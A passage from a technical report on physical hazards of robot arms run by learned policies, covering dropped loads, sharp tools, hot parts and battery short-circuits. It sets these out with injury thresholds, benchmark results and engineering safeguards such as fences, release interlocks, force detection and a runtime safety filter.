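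Drops caused by stopping also tend to happen when someone is nearby, because speed and separation monitoring stops the arm when a person comes close. In the earlier worked example, an arm moving at 1.0 m/s needed a separation of 1.13 m and travelled 0.25 m before it came to rest. If the grip fails as braking begins and the load leaves horizontally from a height of 1.5 m, it lands 0.65 s after the sensor detected the person, 0.65 m from where the arm was at detection. At the assumed 1.6 m/s, the person has covered just over a metre by then. Keeping the person clear of the load would require a separation of about 1.94 m.

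An engineer can reduce the risk by making the arm brake more gently. According to DGUV, the standards do not specify how the arm should slow during a controlled stop, so the manufacturer decides this through its risk assessment. With a grip force of 60 N per finger, the arm would need at least 0.24 s to stop from 2 m/s without losing the 2 kg load. The longer stop adds about 0.37 m to the separation distance, because the arm travels 0.14 m farther and the walking person 0.23 m farther.

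Even if a robot normally brakes gently, a power cut or serious fault can still trigger a category 0 stop. If the gripper draws its power from the circuit that the stop cuts, it may lose its grip just when it needs the most force. ABB warns of more frequent limit violations when an outside computer steers the arm, which would give a weak grasp more chances to fail.

### Drops by learned policies

A learned policy usually determines where the robot grasps an object and when it opens the gripper. The robot can therefore use a weak grasp or let go too early, even if every component works.

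In recent benchmarks, drops make up a small share of failures. *PACE-Bench* (2026) classified 155 failed attempts by three vision-language-action models according to the stage where each one failed. Only two failed at keeping a stable hold, compared with 34 at grasping and 52 at placing or inserting the object. The number of drops could be higher, since some placing failures may have involved a drop and 27 failures fitted no category.

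*Spa-Bench* (Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias, 2026) tested policies on a real tabletop arm and included "premature release or drop" as one of nine types of failure. In two of the tasks, the robot had to choose an object by its position in a row or by its state, such as upside-down. Three policies failed 156 of 300 attempts with combinations of words and objects that they had not met in training. The main problem in 149 of those failures was choosing the wrong object, so a drop was the main problem in at most seven. If an object slips before the robot starts to carry it, the benchmark counts this as a failed grasp, not a drop.

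The shares of drops could rise as policies get better at choosing objects, because a robot has to pick something up before it can drop it. They were also measured with objects such as cups, pens and toy blocks, which would hurt nobody if dropped.

Humanoid robots have had more trouble with carrying. In *VioLA* (2026), a humanoid was supposed to take a bottle from a person, walk to a table and set it down upright. In all five trials it let go while the bottle was tilted, and the bottle fell. The same policy dropped a coat in one of five trials and knocked over a shampoo bottle while reaching for it in three of five. Five trials per task are too few for a reliable failure rate, but the policy succeeded in 31 of 35 trials on the other tasks, so it was not generally incompetent.

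A grasp can also seem secure at first and fail later. *AeroManip-VLA* (2026) tested policies for a flying robot that picks up household objects. After each successful pick, the same expert controller carried the object, so that grasps by different policies could be compared. Some grasps failed on the way. The paper concludes that testing each skill separately, from a starting state prepared by an expert, can overestimate performance on the whole task. In one set of tasks, objects also toppled after release, cracker boxes in 57% of episodes and sugar boxes in 43%.

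*SLIM* (2025) reports that a four-legged robot with a gripper sometimes released a cube too early and dropped it just outside the target basket. In rare cases, the robot's fingers hid the cube from the camera, and it hovered over the basket without letting go.

Learned control can also reduce slipping. *Zero-shot Whole-Body Manipulation with a Large-Scale Soft Robotic Torso* (2025) compared a learned policy with a fixed motion while disturbances acted on the robot. The learned policy let 50 objects slip, compared with 112 for the fixed motion. But the policy often overcorrected, and in 48 cases the object tipped over instead of slipping. As a result, the policy completed 850 attempts, only 28 more than the fixed motion.

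None of these figures gives the rate at which a policy drops heavy loads, which is what a risk assessment would need.

### Accident records

Few recorded robot accidents involve a falling or flying load. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) analysed 369 accidents that injured operators in Korea between 2009 and 2019. The robot trapped or crushed somebody in 191 of them, and 134 were collisions. Only 12 people (3%) were hit by an object that flew off when robot parts or tools came apart.

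US records show a similar pattern. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 severe accidents from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. These injuries suggest crushing and blows from the arm, although a falling part could also fracture a skull. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* lists 20 accidents under the keyword "robot" from January 2019 to February 2024. Most headings describe a worker crushed or struck by a machine. One describes an employee who died in October 2019 after a rejected fibre-concrete board struck them, but does not specify whether a robot was holding the board.

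These numbers come mostly from factories, where fences usually keep people away from both the arm and its load, so we can learn little from them about what would happen if people worked beside or beneath a loaded arm. Accidents with other lifting equipment give some idea. A 2015 report on RecallCheck describes a quarter-inch steel sheet, 8 by 20 feet, that slipped out of a crane's plate clamp and broke a worker's right foot in four places. The clamp held its load as a gripper does, though a sheet of that size weighs about 740 kg, far more than most robots can lift. In a July 2024 case, also on RecallCheck, somebody switched on a machine while a worker was repairing equipment inside its cell, and a piece of the machine fell on his head and fractured a vertebra in his neck.

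### Measures that work whatever the robot grasps

A fence that is strong and high enough protects people even when the robot has a bad grasp on its load. In the manual for one of its arms, ABB (2013) tells installers to build a fence that can withstand the load if the arm drops or releases it at maximum speed. They must calculate that speed from the maximum speed of each axis and the arm's position in the cell, and also allow for a rotating tool breaking. Adept gives similar instructions for anything its AdeptSix 300CR arm might throw, including the tooling.

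A risk assessment published by Axelent assumes that the robot could throw a 4 kg part at 10 m/s, so the fence has to withstand ½ × 4 × 10² = 200 J. If the part were released at a height of 1.5 m and hit the foot of the fence, the fall would add 59 J. According to DGUV, no general rule sets the impact resistance of guards, though the standards for turning, milling and drilling machines include tables for steel and polycarbonate. For other machines, the impact resistance has to be calculated or tested.

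A certified speed limit makes it much easier for a fence to contain a thrown part. At 10 m/s, the 4 kg part leaves the gripper with 200 J and could rise 5 m, enough to clear any ordinary fence. At 2 m/s, it leaves with 8 J and rises at most 20 cm. The engineer still needs to leave a margin because the arm can briefly exceed the limit.

Light curtains and laser scanners can stop the arm when somebody approaches, but they cannot stop a load that is already in the air. A load can also pass over a low barrier. DGUV accepts barriers as low as one metre at some manual loading stations, and an arm can easily carry a part higher than that. Its guide also requires that operators at these stations not be exposed to ejected parts, so the installer may need to add a separate screen.

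Where a fence is impractical, limiting how high the robot carries a load can reduce the energy of a drop. An ordinary certified zone with a ceiling can enforce this limit. The table shows how far a load has to fall to reach three of the energies in the bands above.

| Load | 40 J | 80 J | 120 J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 4.1 m | 8.2 m | 12.2 m |
| 2 kg | 2.0 m | 4.1 m | 6.1 m |
| 5 kg | 0.82 m | 1.6 m | 2.4 m |
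| 10 kg | 0.41 m | 0.82 m | 1.2 m |
| 20 kg | 0.20 m | 0.41 m | 0.61 m |

Limiting lift height to 0.8 m would keep the energy of a dropped 5 kg load below 40 J and still let the robot use most tables. A height limit would not work for a 10 kg load, which reaches 40 J at about 0.41 m, lower than a worktop. To set the limit, the engineer needs to know the heaviest load the robot could pick up, but not how the robot will grasp it. The warehouse robot in *Stow* had a similar rule in its planning software, which kept heavy items out of the high compartments.

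A release interlock prevents the gripper from opening in the wrong place. An engineer could route the gripper's opening circuit through the same kind of safety-rated output that can cut a tool's power, and allow the gripper to open only when the arm is at a standstill inside a chosen zone. The standstill condition prevents commanded throws. If the zone extends only 5 cm above a tray, a deliberately released 5 kg load gains no more than 2.5 J as it falls. This interlock would block an early release of the kind seen in *SLIM*, as long as the zone fitted closely around the basket.

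Interlocks are useful for learned policies because a policy may issue a stray command that no programmer wrote. Tien-Smith and colleagues smoothed the jerky arm commands from two of their policies but left the gripper command unfiltered so that the gripper would close without delay. In such a set-up, a single mistaken "open" command goes straight to the gripper. But the interlock cannot prevent a load from slipping or detect a hand on the tray. It also needs a manual override in case the gripper traps somebody's finger.

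Grippers that hold without power prevent drops when the supply fails. A spring can keep the jaws closed, a self-locking screw can hold them in position, a check valve can maintain the vacuum for a time, and a permanent magnet needs no supply. ISO/TR 20218-1 covers grasp-type, vacuum and magnet grippers separately, and has an annex on gripper designs and their safety performance. These designs work just as well with a learned policy, but they only preserve the existing grip and can't correct a poor one, such as holding a bar by one end.

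A retaining wire can catch a gripper that falls from a faulty tool changer. Britannia P&I reports that some shipping companies fit such wires to high-risk equipment in case its fixings fail. The load may still come out of the gripper when the wire snaps tight.

### Measures that depend on the grasp

Gripping harder is the most direct way to prevent slipping. In a cell that handles one known part, the engineer can put its mass, the lowest plausible friction and the hardest possible stop into the grip-force formula and add a margin. When a learned policy picks up whatever it finds, the mass, friction and grasp point are unknown, so a fixed force has to suit every object. The robot in *Stow* always clamped with 80 N, which crushed some lightweight boxes and accounted for 10% of the damage. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, two fingers each applying 80 N would hold 4.9 kg at rest but only 1.6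 kg while braking at 20 m/s² on the way down.

Sensors can show whether the gripper still holds something. The warehouse robot compared its gripper opening with the item's expected width, but had difficulty detecting whether items up to 2 mm thick had been released. A policy that picks up unfamiliar objects has no expected width to compare, though fully closed jaws would still show that the load is gone. Detection usually comes too late to protect a person underneath, because a load falls 1.5 m in 0.55 s.

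A sensor that detects slipping, like the one in the NEO robot's hands, lets the robot tighten its grip before the load falls, without having to identify the object. It suits a learned policy better than the other measures do, but it does not help if the fingers are already pressing as hard as they can.

The robot can also test a grasp just above the surface before it carries the load over anybody's feet. An ordinary lift is a weak test because, for the 2 kg load, it shows only that each finger supplies 33 N, while a hard stop could require 99 N. The transport failures in *AeroManip-VLA* came after picks counted as successful. A better test would jerk the load upwards at the acceleration of the hardest stop. If the arm cannot accelerate that fast, it could carry the load more slowly, so that a stop would cause only a few millimetres of slip.

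## Sharp tools at permitted speeds

An object can be dangerous even when the gripper holds it securely. At 0.25 m/s, the reduced speed of manual mode, a light, blunt arm can do little more than bump someone. The same arm holding a kitchen knife can cut them deeply at that speed, and because the arm is within its limits, nothing triggers the controller to stop it.

### Force and energy per area

A bare knife puts far more pressure on skin than a sheathed one pushed with the same force. In a collision, a narrow edge also concentrates the arm's kinetic energy.

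An arm with an effective mass of 10 kg moving at 0.25 m/s has ½ × 10 × 0.25² = 0.31 J of kinetic energy. Spread over a blunt contact area of 1 cm², this is 0.31 J/cm². Over the 0.4 mm² bare edge from the earlier example, it is 78 J/cm², 250 times as much.

Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2007), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, collected injury thresholds from forensic medicine and biomechanics. Contact bruises and crushes tissue when its energy density exceeds about 2.5 J/cm². The blunt contact in the example stays well below that threshold, and the blade exceeds it about thirtyfold, though a blade does a different kind of damage. For stab wounds, they recommend using the force needed to pierce the skin as the threshold, which averages 76.5 N for bare skin and 173 N through three layers of ordinary clothing.

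The edition of ISO 10218 then in force let a robot work with people if it met any one of three conditions: a tool speed of at most 0.25 m/s, power of at most 80 W, or a static force of at most 150 N. The 150 N limit is nearly twice the force needed to push a knife through bare skin.

### Blunt impacts and stabs

The 2007 paper also describes crash tests with robots of very different sizes, the largest weighing 2,350 kg. The researchers rated the impacts by the Head Injury Criterion, a measure from car-crash testing based on how sharply the head accelerates. At speeds up to 2 m/s, every robot's impact fell in the lowest injury band, and the 2,350 kg robot scored only slightly higher than one a tenth of its weight. At 3.7 m/s, the estimated chance of a serious head injury was only 3.6%.

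These results apply to a head that is free to move, and the criterion does not cover broken bones. In the paper's simulations, a heavy robot could fracture most facial bones at 0.5 to 1.0 m/s. With the head clamped, every robot in the comparison could break the upper jaw at 2 m/s.

Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2011) carried out the founding study of sharp tools, *Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics*. They fitted a robot arm with a scalpel, a kitchen knife, a steak knife, scissors and a screwdriver, each glued into a rigid mounting so that it would not flex and soften the impact. They tested the tools first on a block of silicone and then on biological tissue.

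In the first tests, the arm tried to push the kitchen knife 80 mm into the silicone at 0.25 m/s. When the arm did not react to the collision, the knife went in 35 mm, with a force of 220 N. According to Live Science's *Knife-Wielding Robots Could Soon Invade the Kitchen*, which covers an earlier version of the work, the arm stopped there only because of a mechanism meant to protect the robot. A wound that deep could reach the heart through the chest. Silicone differs from flesh, but many of the wounds in tests on a dead pig's leg were also deep enough to kill a person.

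By contrast, Haddadin and colleagues consider blunt impacts a very limited risk at speeds up to 2 m/s if the person can recoil. But the controller has more time to respond to a stab. A blunt blow to the head ends too quickly for any collision detection to soften it, whereas a knife moving at 0.25 m/s takes 0.14 s to travel 35 mm.

The arm in these experiments had a torque sensor in every joint and could stop or go slack when it detected an unexpected force. With this reaction switched on, the knife went less than a quarter of an inch (6 mm) into the silicone. Haddadin then let the robot stab at his arm, and only the fastest attempt, at 0.75 m/s, scratched him. But he held his arm out in the air, where it could give way, unlike a hand flat on a worktop.

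### Energy thresholds for unsharpened edges

Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, measured how much energy it takes for an edge to break the skin. They used pigs' front feet to represent human hands, and the small dew claws to represent fingers. The foot hung on a pendulum, free to swing away, with an effective mass of 2.6 kg (a hand and forearm) or 6.4 kg (a whole arm). A second pendulum represented the robot and struck the foot with one of three aluminium shapes.

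The wedge was a straight ridge where two faces met at 90°. The corner, which the paper calls an "edge", came to a point. The sheet was 1.6 mm thick, like a circuit board. The robot pendulum was tested with five effective masses from 1.4 to 9.5 kg, at speeds of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 m/s. It hit the skin at 45° or 70° instead of head-on, so the shape slid along the surface. Each combination was tested six times, for a total of 1,080 tests.

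The tests produced 409 imprints, 107 cuts, 50 abrasions and 7 tendon injuries. Injuries worse than an imprint occurred in 19% of tests at 70° and 11% at 45°, a difference too large to be due to chance. The corner cut skin at all three speeds, while the wedge and sheet cut it mostly at 2 m/s.

Kirschner and colleagues then reanalysed two sets of head-on tests from 2024: the 351 drop tests on clamped dew claws from *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* and the 720 free collisions from *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*. The table gives the resulting thresholds for the robot's kinetic energy, for open skin injuries in free contact.

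| Free contact | Wedge | Sheet | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding along the skin (70°) | 2.68 J | 1.10 J | 0.78 J |
| Head-on (90°) | 0.91 J | 0.70 J | 0.15 J |

With the dew claw clamped, the thresholds for the three shapes were only 0.05 to 0.09 J, so room to recoil raised the threshold at least eightfold for the wedge and sheet but only two- or threefold for the corner. The increase was probably smaller for the corner because a point breaks the skin before the hand has moved far.

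The paper concludes that sliding contact allows more than twice the energy of head-on contact. This is true for the wedge and corner, but the ratio for the sheet is 1.6. The head-on figure is safer to use in every case because nobody can predict the angle of an accidental collision.

Each of these thresholds is a fifth percentile, so 5% of the injuries in the tests happened at lower energies. That is not the same as a 5% chance of injury, and the figure depends on which energies the researchers tested. The gentlest sliding test with the corner used ½ × 1.43 × 1.0² = 0.72 J, so the threshold of 0.78 J is just above the bottom of the tested range. Some cuts occurred at the lowest settings, and Kirschner and colleagues call for gentler tests to find the true threshold.

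Pig skin may also be tougher than human skin. Slaughterhouses treat it with heat, which changes its structure. It is between 1 and 6 mm thick, compared with about 2.3 mm on the back of a human hand. The 2024 drop tests included 117 on chicken drumsticks, whose skin is thinner. On average, the corner cut the chicken skin at 78 N and the pig skin at 496 N. Kirschner and colleagues assume that human thresholds are no higher than those for pigs, and the human thresholds may well be lower.

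None of the shapes was sharpened, which is the most important limitation for a kitchen robot. The thresholds apply to the rim of a circuit board or the corner of a bracket, and a knife would need less energy to cut. They also cover only hands and fingers, and a screwdriver could injure an eye much more easily.

### The speeds these thresholds allow

An arm with effective mass m keeps its kinetic energy within a threshold E at speeds up to v = √(2E/m). The table gives this maximum speed for head-on contact, using the lowest clamped threshold.

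| Effective mass | Clamped (0.05 J) | Free, corner (0.15 J) | Free, sheet (0.70 J) | Free, wedge (0.91 J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 kg | 0.25 m/s | 0.43 m/s | 0.94 m/s | 1.07 m/s |
| 3 kg | 0.18 m/s | 0.32 m/s | 0.68 m/s | 0.78 m/s |
| 6 kg | 0.13 m/s | 0.22 m/s | 0.48 m/s | 0.55 m/s |
| 10 kg | 0.10 m/s | 0.17 m/s | 0.37 m/s | 0.43 m/s |

At 0.25 m/s, an effective mass of 1.6 kg has 0.05 J of kinetic energy. The free-collision study gives a typical effective mass of 3 to 6 kg for one popular lightweight arm, or 0.09 to 0.19 J at that speed. This range exceeds the clamped threshold for all three shapes, and its upper end also exceeds the free threshold for the corner.

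In the same study, at speeds below 0.5 m/s, the wedge and sheet made no cuts in free contact, but the corner still broke the skin in 17% of tests with the heavier arm pendulum.

The drop-test study had suggested that even a clamped hand could avoid open wounds at speeds below about 0.5 m/s. The reanalysis makes that limit look far too high, because an effective mass of 0.4 kg reaches 0.05 J at 0.5 m/s, and all ordinary robot arms are heavier than that.

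The same researchers tried out their drop-test data on a real arm at much lower speeds. A screwdriver moving at 0.1 m/s and a circuit board moving at 0.2 m/s hit clamped dew claws 29 times in total and left 21 imprints but no open wounds. The effective masses were 1.50 and 1.92 kg, so the energies were about 0.008 and 0.04 J, both below the later threshold.

The researchers got the effective mass that low by using a simulation to find a suitable posture for the arm. A learned policy chooses its own postures, so an engineer would have to assume a higher mass and a lower speed.

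### When the motors keep pushing

The arm's kinetic energy at impact does not include the energy its motors add during contact. The motors add little in a brief impact when the hand is free, because the hand moves away. If the hand is trapped, an arm under position control keeps pushing towards its target position, and the motors press harder the longer the tool is kept from reaching it.

If the force in the silicone test rose steadily to 220 N over 35 mm, the knife did ½ × 220 × 0.035 = 3.9 J of work. Even if the entire 14 kg arm had been moving at 0.25 m/s, its kinetic energy would have been only 0.44 J. The motors must have provided most of the rest.

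Slowing such an arm to 0.05 m/s would cut its kinetic energy by a factor of 25 but might barely reduce the depth of the wound. The knife would take 0.7 s instead of 0.14 s to go in 35 mm. That would give the person more time to pull away, if they could, and the controller more time to detect the force.

The clamped thresholds barely account for this effect. In the drop tests, the weight rested on the dew claw after the impact and pressed on it with only 6 to 36 N. The tests did not measure what happens when a robot stays below 0.05 J on impact and then keeps pushing with 100 N.

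### What the official limits exclude

The force and pressure limits for power and force limiting come from pain experiments and assume blunt contact. Zimmermann (2024), in *Occupational Safety in Collaborative Robot Applications*, a presentation for DGUV, puts the load limit at the 75th percentile of the pain threshold. Read literally, this means three-quarters of the people tested had begun to feel pain at or below the limit. The limit is meant to prevent injury but allows some pain.

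Basing contact limits on pain makes sense for a blunt surface, which usually hurts before it does damage, but less sense for a blade, since people often notice a paper cut only after it has happened.

The standards' thresholds apply to contact areas of at least 1 cm². DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes research on limits for "semi-sharp and blunt" impacts. For anything sharper, the advice to designers in Zimmermann's slides is simply to avoid pointed or sharp contours. ISO's 2023 specification for measuring contact forces and pressures excludes friction and shearing, so it has no test for a blade drawn across the skin.

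On 23 June 2025, ISO began a project on biomechanical thresholds and data for robots and moving machine parts. The project, *Collaborative Safety* (15066-1), is meant to replace the 2016 technical specification on contact with robots. It is listed as an approved work item, an early stage before a full draft, and its title doesn't indicate whether it will include edges.

A related ISO draft, *Safety of machinery* (2025), proposes force, pressure and energy limits for contact between people and moving machine parts, but ISO sent it back to committee instead of publishing it. An engineer who needs a safe speed for an arm holding a screwdriver can therefore consult the pig data but has no official figure to cite.

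### Remedies, and the knife nobody planned for

Most of the usual remedies assume that an engineer knows the tool's length, shape and direction. Nobody knows these when a robot running a learned policy picks up a knife that wasn't planned for.

#### Tool-orientation limits

Tool-orientation limits are the only motion limits that directly address sharp tools. If an engineer requires a fixed screwdriver to point within 15° of straight down, the tip cannot point at the face or chest of someone standing beside the robot. At that tolerance, the end of a 200 mm tool can swing only about 5 cm to the side.

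The limit still allows the tool to move downwards, which could pin a hand to the table. It also offers little protection from a blade's edge, since a knife that points down while the arm moves sideways can slice anyone in its path. The pig tests suggest that sliding contact is the milder kind, but that finding covers only unsharpened shapes, and sharpened blades are made to slice.

The orientation limit can make an unplanned knife more dangerous. The limit applies to the gripper, but the direction of the blade depends on how the gripper holds the knife. A gripper that picks up a knife from a table usually points down, with the blade sticking out horizontally. A limit that keeps the gripper vertical would then hold the blade level as the arm carries it past people.

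#### Sheaths and guards

A sheath removes the hazard by enlarging the area of contact. If the covering has a blunt face of at least 1 cm², the existing pressure limits apply again, and the engineer can test the arm with an ordinary force and pressure gauge. A spring-loaded sleeve can cover a screwdriver's tip until it meets the screw, so the tip is exposed only while it is in use.

A protective sleeve works for a tool that belongs to the robot, because someone can design the sleeve and check that it stays on. If the robot picks up a knife that nobody planned for it to use, somebody would have to have covered the blade beforehand. A knife block covers the blades only until the robot pulls one out.

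#### Force detection

Force detection does not depend on recognising the knife. The arm responds to resistance, whatever it is holding. How deep the blade goes depends on the speed v, the reaction time t and the deceleration a:

depth = vt + v²/2a

In the earlier example of separation monitoring, the system took 0.1 s to react and braked from 1.0 m/s in 0.3 s. With the same reaction time and deceleration, a blade moving at 0.25 m/s would travel 34 mm after contact, about as far as the knife went into the silicone when the robot did not react to the collision. A reaction time of 0.01 s and a deceleration of 10 m/s² would reduce the distance to 5.6 mm. At 0.1 m/s, with this faster reaction and braking, the blade would travel 1.5 mm, less than the thickness of the skin on the back of the hand. Skin also dents before it breaks, which gives the robot arm slightly more distance to stop.

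The arm must also detect the force before it reaches 76.5 N, preferably well before. If the controller infers the force from joint torques, the force at which it reacts depends on the arm's posture. A torque of 20 N·m, the stopping threshold in Bricher and Müller's tests, corresponds to 25 N acting 0.8 m from the joint but to 100 N acting 0.2 m from it.

A nearly straight arm pushing along its own length is the worst case, because the line of force passes close to the joints and produces little torque. Haddadin and colleagues calculated in 2007 that such an arm could break a clamped upper jaw when within 27 cm of full stretch, and that collision detection reduced this range to about 2 cm. The bone in their example withstood 660 N. A knife can injure with much less force, so the dangerous range would be wider.

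Live Science points out that the method cannot distinguish slicing a tomato from hitting a baseball that has rolled onto the chopping board. If the robot has to cut something that resists more than skin does, a threshold that lets it do the job also lets it cut a person.

#### Banning edges from shared work

Removing sharp objects is the simplest remedy, and official advice favours it. But it does not suit assembly work. *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* argues that edges and corners can never be avoided completely in such work, because the parts themselves may be sharp.

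A ban on knives offers no protection once the robot is holding one. Even if the knives are locked away, a dropped mug can break into sharp pieces, and a robot told to tidy up may well pick them up.

#### Treating every load as sharp

An engineer could instead set the speed limit as if the gripper always held something with an edge. *On making robots understand safety* (2012) describes a more flexible version, a motion supervisor that calculates a safe speed from the arm's effective mass and the shape of whatever might strike a person. This keeps the arm from moving more slowly than it needs to when the tool is known, but the supervisor would have to assume the most dangerous shape when it isn't.

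For an effective mass of 6 kg, the clamped threshold allows 0.13 m/s, so carrying an object one metre would take nearly 8 s. The engineer could apply that limit only in zones where a hand might be trapped, such as just above a worktop or next to a wall, and allow 0.22 m/s elsewhere. Ordinary certified limits can enforce both speeds without the robot having to identify the load.

Both figures are for unsharpened aluminium, though. For a kitchen knife, an engineer would have to choose a lower speed without a measured threshold to base it on, and would still need fast force detection to stop the motors from pushing the blade in.

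## Heat, electricity and chemicals carried by the robot

A casting fresh from the furnace can burn someone who leans against it even when the robot arm is still. A charged battery or a leaking solvent line can also injure someone without any motion, whereas a blade cuts only if the arm or the person moves. A slow or stopped arm can even make the injury from a hot part worse, because the severity of a burn depends on how long the contact lasts.

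### Burn thresholds

ISO's *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2006), which ISO confirmed unchanged in 2022, gives burn thresholds for skin on hot surfaces. A burn threshold is the lowest surface temperature at which contact of a given length causes a superficial partial-thickness burn, which usually blisters. CENELEC's *Temperatures of hot surfaces likely to be touched* (2007), a free guide from the European electrical standards body, reproduces the thresholds for long contacts.

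| Material | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 8 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal | 51 °C | 48 °C | 43 °C |
| Ceramics, glass, stone | 56 °C | 48 °C | 43 °C |
| Plastics, wood | 60 °C | 48 °C | 43 °C |

For contacts of 1 to 10 s the guide has only graphs, and it draws the thresholds as bands because nobody knows the boundary exactly. The material matters most in these short contacts. When two thick objects touch firmly, the surface between them settles almost at once at

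T = (b₁T₁ + b₂T₂) / (b₁ + b₂)

where b is the square root of each material's thermal inertia (its density times its conductivity times its specific heat). From CENELEC's table, b is about 12.8 for steel, 1.5 for skin and 0.5 for wood, in matching units. Steel at 65 °C therefore brings skin that starts at 32.5 °C to about 62 °C, while wood at 65 °C brings it only to about 40 °C.

*"Streets of Fire" revisited*, a study of summer contact burns in Arizona, cites experiments from 1947 in which second-degree burns took 5 s at 60 °C and 2 s at 65 °C. Skin at 62 °C should therefore burn in 2 to 5 s. A worker who brushes against the steel part and pulls away within 1 s should avoid a burn, but one who touches it for 5 s gets a second-degree burn.

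NASA bases its limits on pain instead. In *A New Approach to Defining Human Touch Temperature Standards*, Ungar and Stroud (2016) calculate the temperature at which a point 0.25 mm under the skin reaches 44 °C, where pain begins. Their formula allows steel at 73 °C for a 1 s touch, 55 °C for 5 s and 47 °C for a minute. The 65 °C part is 8 degrees below the first limit and 10 degrees above the second. The limits for cold parts also depend on contact time. Steel can be at about −15 °C for a 1 s touch, but must be 8 °C or warmer for a minute's contact.

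An engineer has to assume a contact time to choose a safe temperature for a load. CENELEC assumes 0.5 to 1 s for adults, 1 to 4 s for elderly people and 15 s for children under two, whose reflexes are too slow to pull away sooner. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Heated System Surface Conditions that Produce Contact Burn Injuries* (2020) uses 5 s for industry and 60 s for consumer products, so a part that would pass in a factory could fail in a kitchen because of the assumed contact time alone.

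### What stopping the arm does to a burn

Slowing the arm probably makes little difference to the burn risk at realistic speeds. Suppose the steel part has a flat face 50 mm long that slides across the back of a hand. Each point on the skin touches it for 0.2 s at 0.25 m/s and for 0.5 s at 0.1 m/s, both too short for a burn at 65 °C. The contact would last 5 s only if the arm moved at 10 mm/s and the person left their hand there. The 300 °C bolt in the earlier example could cause a burn in any of these contact times.

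If the hand is trapped, a protective stop that leaves the arm braked holds the hot part against the skin until someone frees the hand. The contact times above are all for a person who can pull away. If freeing the hand takes a minute, the burn threshold for metal is 51 °C, so a 55 °C part that is harmless to brush against can cause a burn.

Pressing a hot surface harder against skin causes a burn sooner, because the pressure closes small air gaps that slow the heat. *The Influence of Object Shape, Size, Contact Resistance, and Applied Heat Flux (2020)* simulated skin against metal plates, counting a burn when the base of the outer skin layer had received a heat dose equal to 600 minutes at 43 °C. Above 43 °C, each extra degree halves the time needed. With an 80 °C plate 5 mm thick, a burn took 3.6 s in loose contact and 0.5 s in much closer contact. NASA's pain limits assume the same loose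 contact as the 3.6 s case, so they suit an astronaut's fingertip touching a surface better than a hand pinned against a fixture.

A thin part is less dangerous because the skin cools it. In the same simulations, an aluminium plate 100 mm thick had to start at 54 °C to cause a burn in one minute, but a 1 mm plate had to start at 78 °C. A heated tool, such as a soldering iron or a hot-glue nozzle, is still dangerous when thin because its heater replaces the heat lost to the skin.

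None of these experiments involved a robot, so the case against stopping is based on calculation. It applies only after contact, and stopping before contact is still the best outcome. After contact, the arm should back away a few centimetres or go slack so that the person can push it off. Opening the gripper is a poor substitute because the hot part may land on the same hand.

Most useful measures concern the part. It can cool on a rack before the robot takes it near people, or the robot can carry it in an insulated holder. A temperature check at the pick-up point can also keep hot parts out of a shared area, but a non-contact thermometer may read far too low on shiny metal, which gives off little infrared. CENELEC calls for a contact sensor when measuring surface temperature, and an engineer could build one into the fixture that holds the part before pick-up.

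### Short circuits across two terminals

If a robot arm places a metal bar across both terminals of a loose battery cell, the cell discharges through the bar. At 3.7 V, with a total resistance of 2 milliohms, the current would be 1,850 A and the heating nearly 7 kW. That can throw molten metal or start a fire even if the arm moves gently, and a protective stop at the moment of contact would leave the bar in place.

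Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, studied this hazard with learned policies. Let d₁ and d₂ be the gaps between the carried object and the two terminals, and ρ a safety margin. An ordinary keep-out rule forbids the object from coming within ρ of either terminal:

d₁ ≤ ρ or d₂ ≤ ρ

The short circuit needs both at once:

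d₁ ≤ ρ and d₂ ≤ ρ

The keep-out rule therefore also forbids positions near a single terminal, where the robot may need to work. A fixed zone for the gripper cannot match the second condition either, because that condition depends on the size and angle of the load. One carton in the study reached 18 mm from its centre when edge-on to the terminals and 34 mm along its diagonal. A conductor of that shape, centred between terminals 50 mm apart, would clear each by 7 mm when edge-on but span both when its diagonal lined up with them, and the gripper could be in the same place in both cases.

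#### How the filter works

The policy was OpenVLA, the open vision-language-action model described earlier. The filter checked each movement OpenVLA proposed before the robot made it. It projected the movement three steps ahead, calculated the gaps and rejected the movement if it broke the rule in use. Cao and colleagues tried both rules above and a composite rule, which set one margin for approaching both terminals and a smaller one for approaching either terminal alone.

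They also compared four responses to a rejected movement. The robot could hold its position, retreat in the direction that gained the most clearance, try a list of alternatives, starting with those closest to the policy's command, or make a calculated correction that stayed close to that command.

All the tests ran in LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, with grocery items standing in for conductors. In the main test, a pair of terminals stood at carrying height between the pick-up and drop-off points. An attempt counted as hazardous if the item came within 20 mm of both terminals at the same time. The table gives the results under this rule, with 192 attempts per row.

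| Response to a rejected movement | Tasks completed | Hazardous attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% |
| Hold position | 14.6% | 3.6% |
| Retreat | 42.7% | 1.6% |
| Calculated correction | 46.9% | 14.1% |
| Nearest listed alternative | 50.0% | 21.9% |

Retreating removed most of the hazard and lowered the task completion rate by about two percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Holding was no safer and lowered the rate by about 30 points. It stopped the robot on a fifth of all steps, compared with 2% for retreating, presumably because the policy kept outputting the movement that the filter had just blocked. The two gentler corrections kept the robot working but left it close to the boundary, where it could drift back into danger.

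The choice of rule mattered much less than the margin. The either-terminal rule with a 10 mm margin also left 1.6% of attempts hazardous, and the robot completed 44.3% of tasks. With a 5 mm margin, the either-terminal rule left 8.0% of attempts hazardous and the other rule left 31.2%, but that difference was an effect of the margin. An object on its way to both terminals usually gets close to one of them first, so a wide enough keep-out catches it. The rules are logically different, but in these layouts an engineer could have ignored the difference and tuned the margin.

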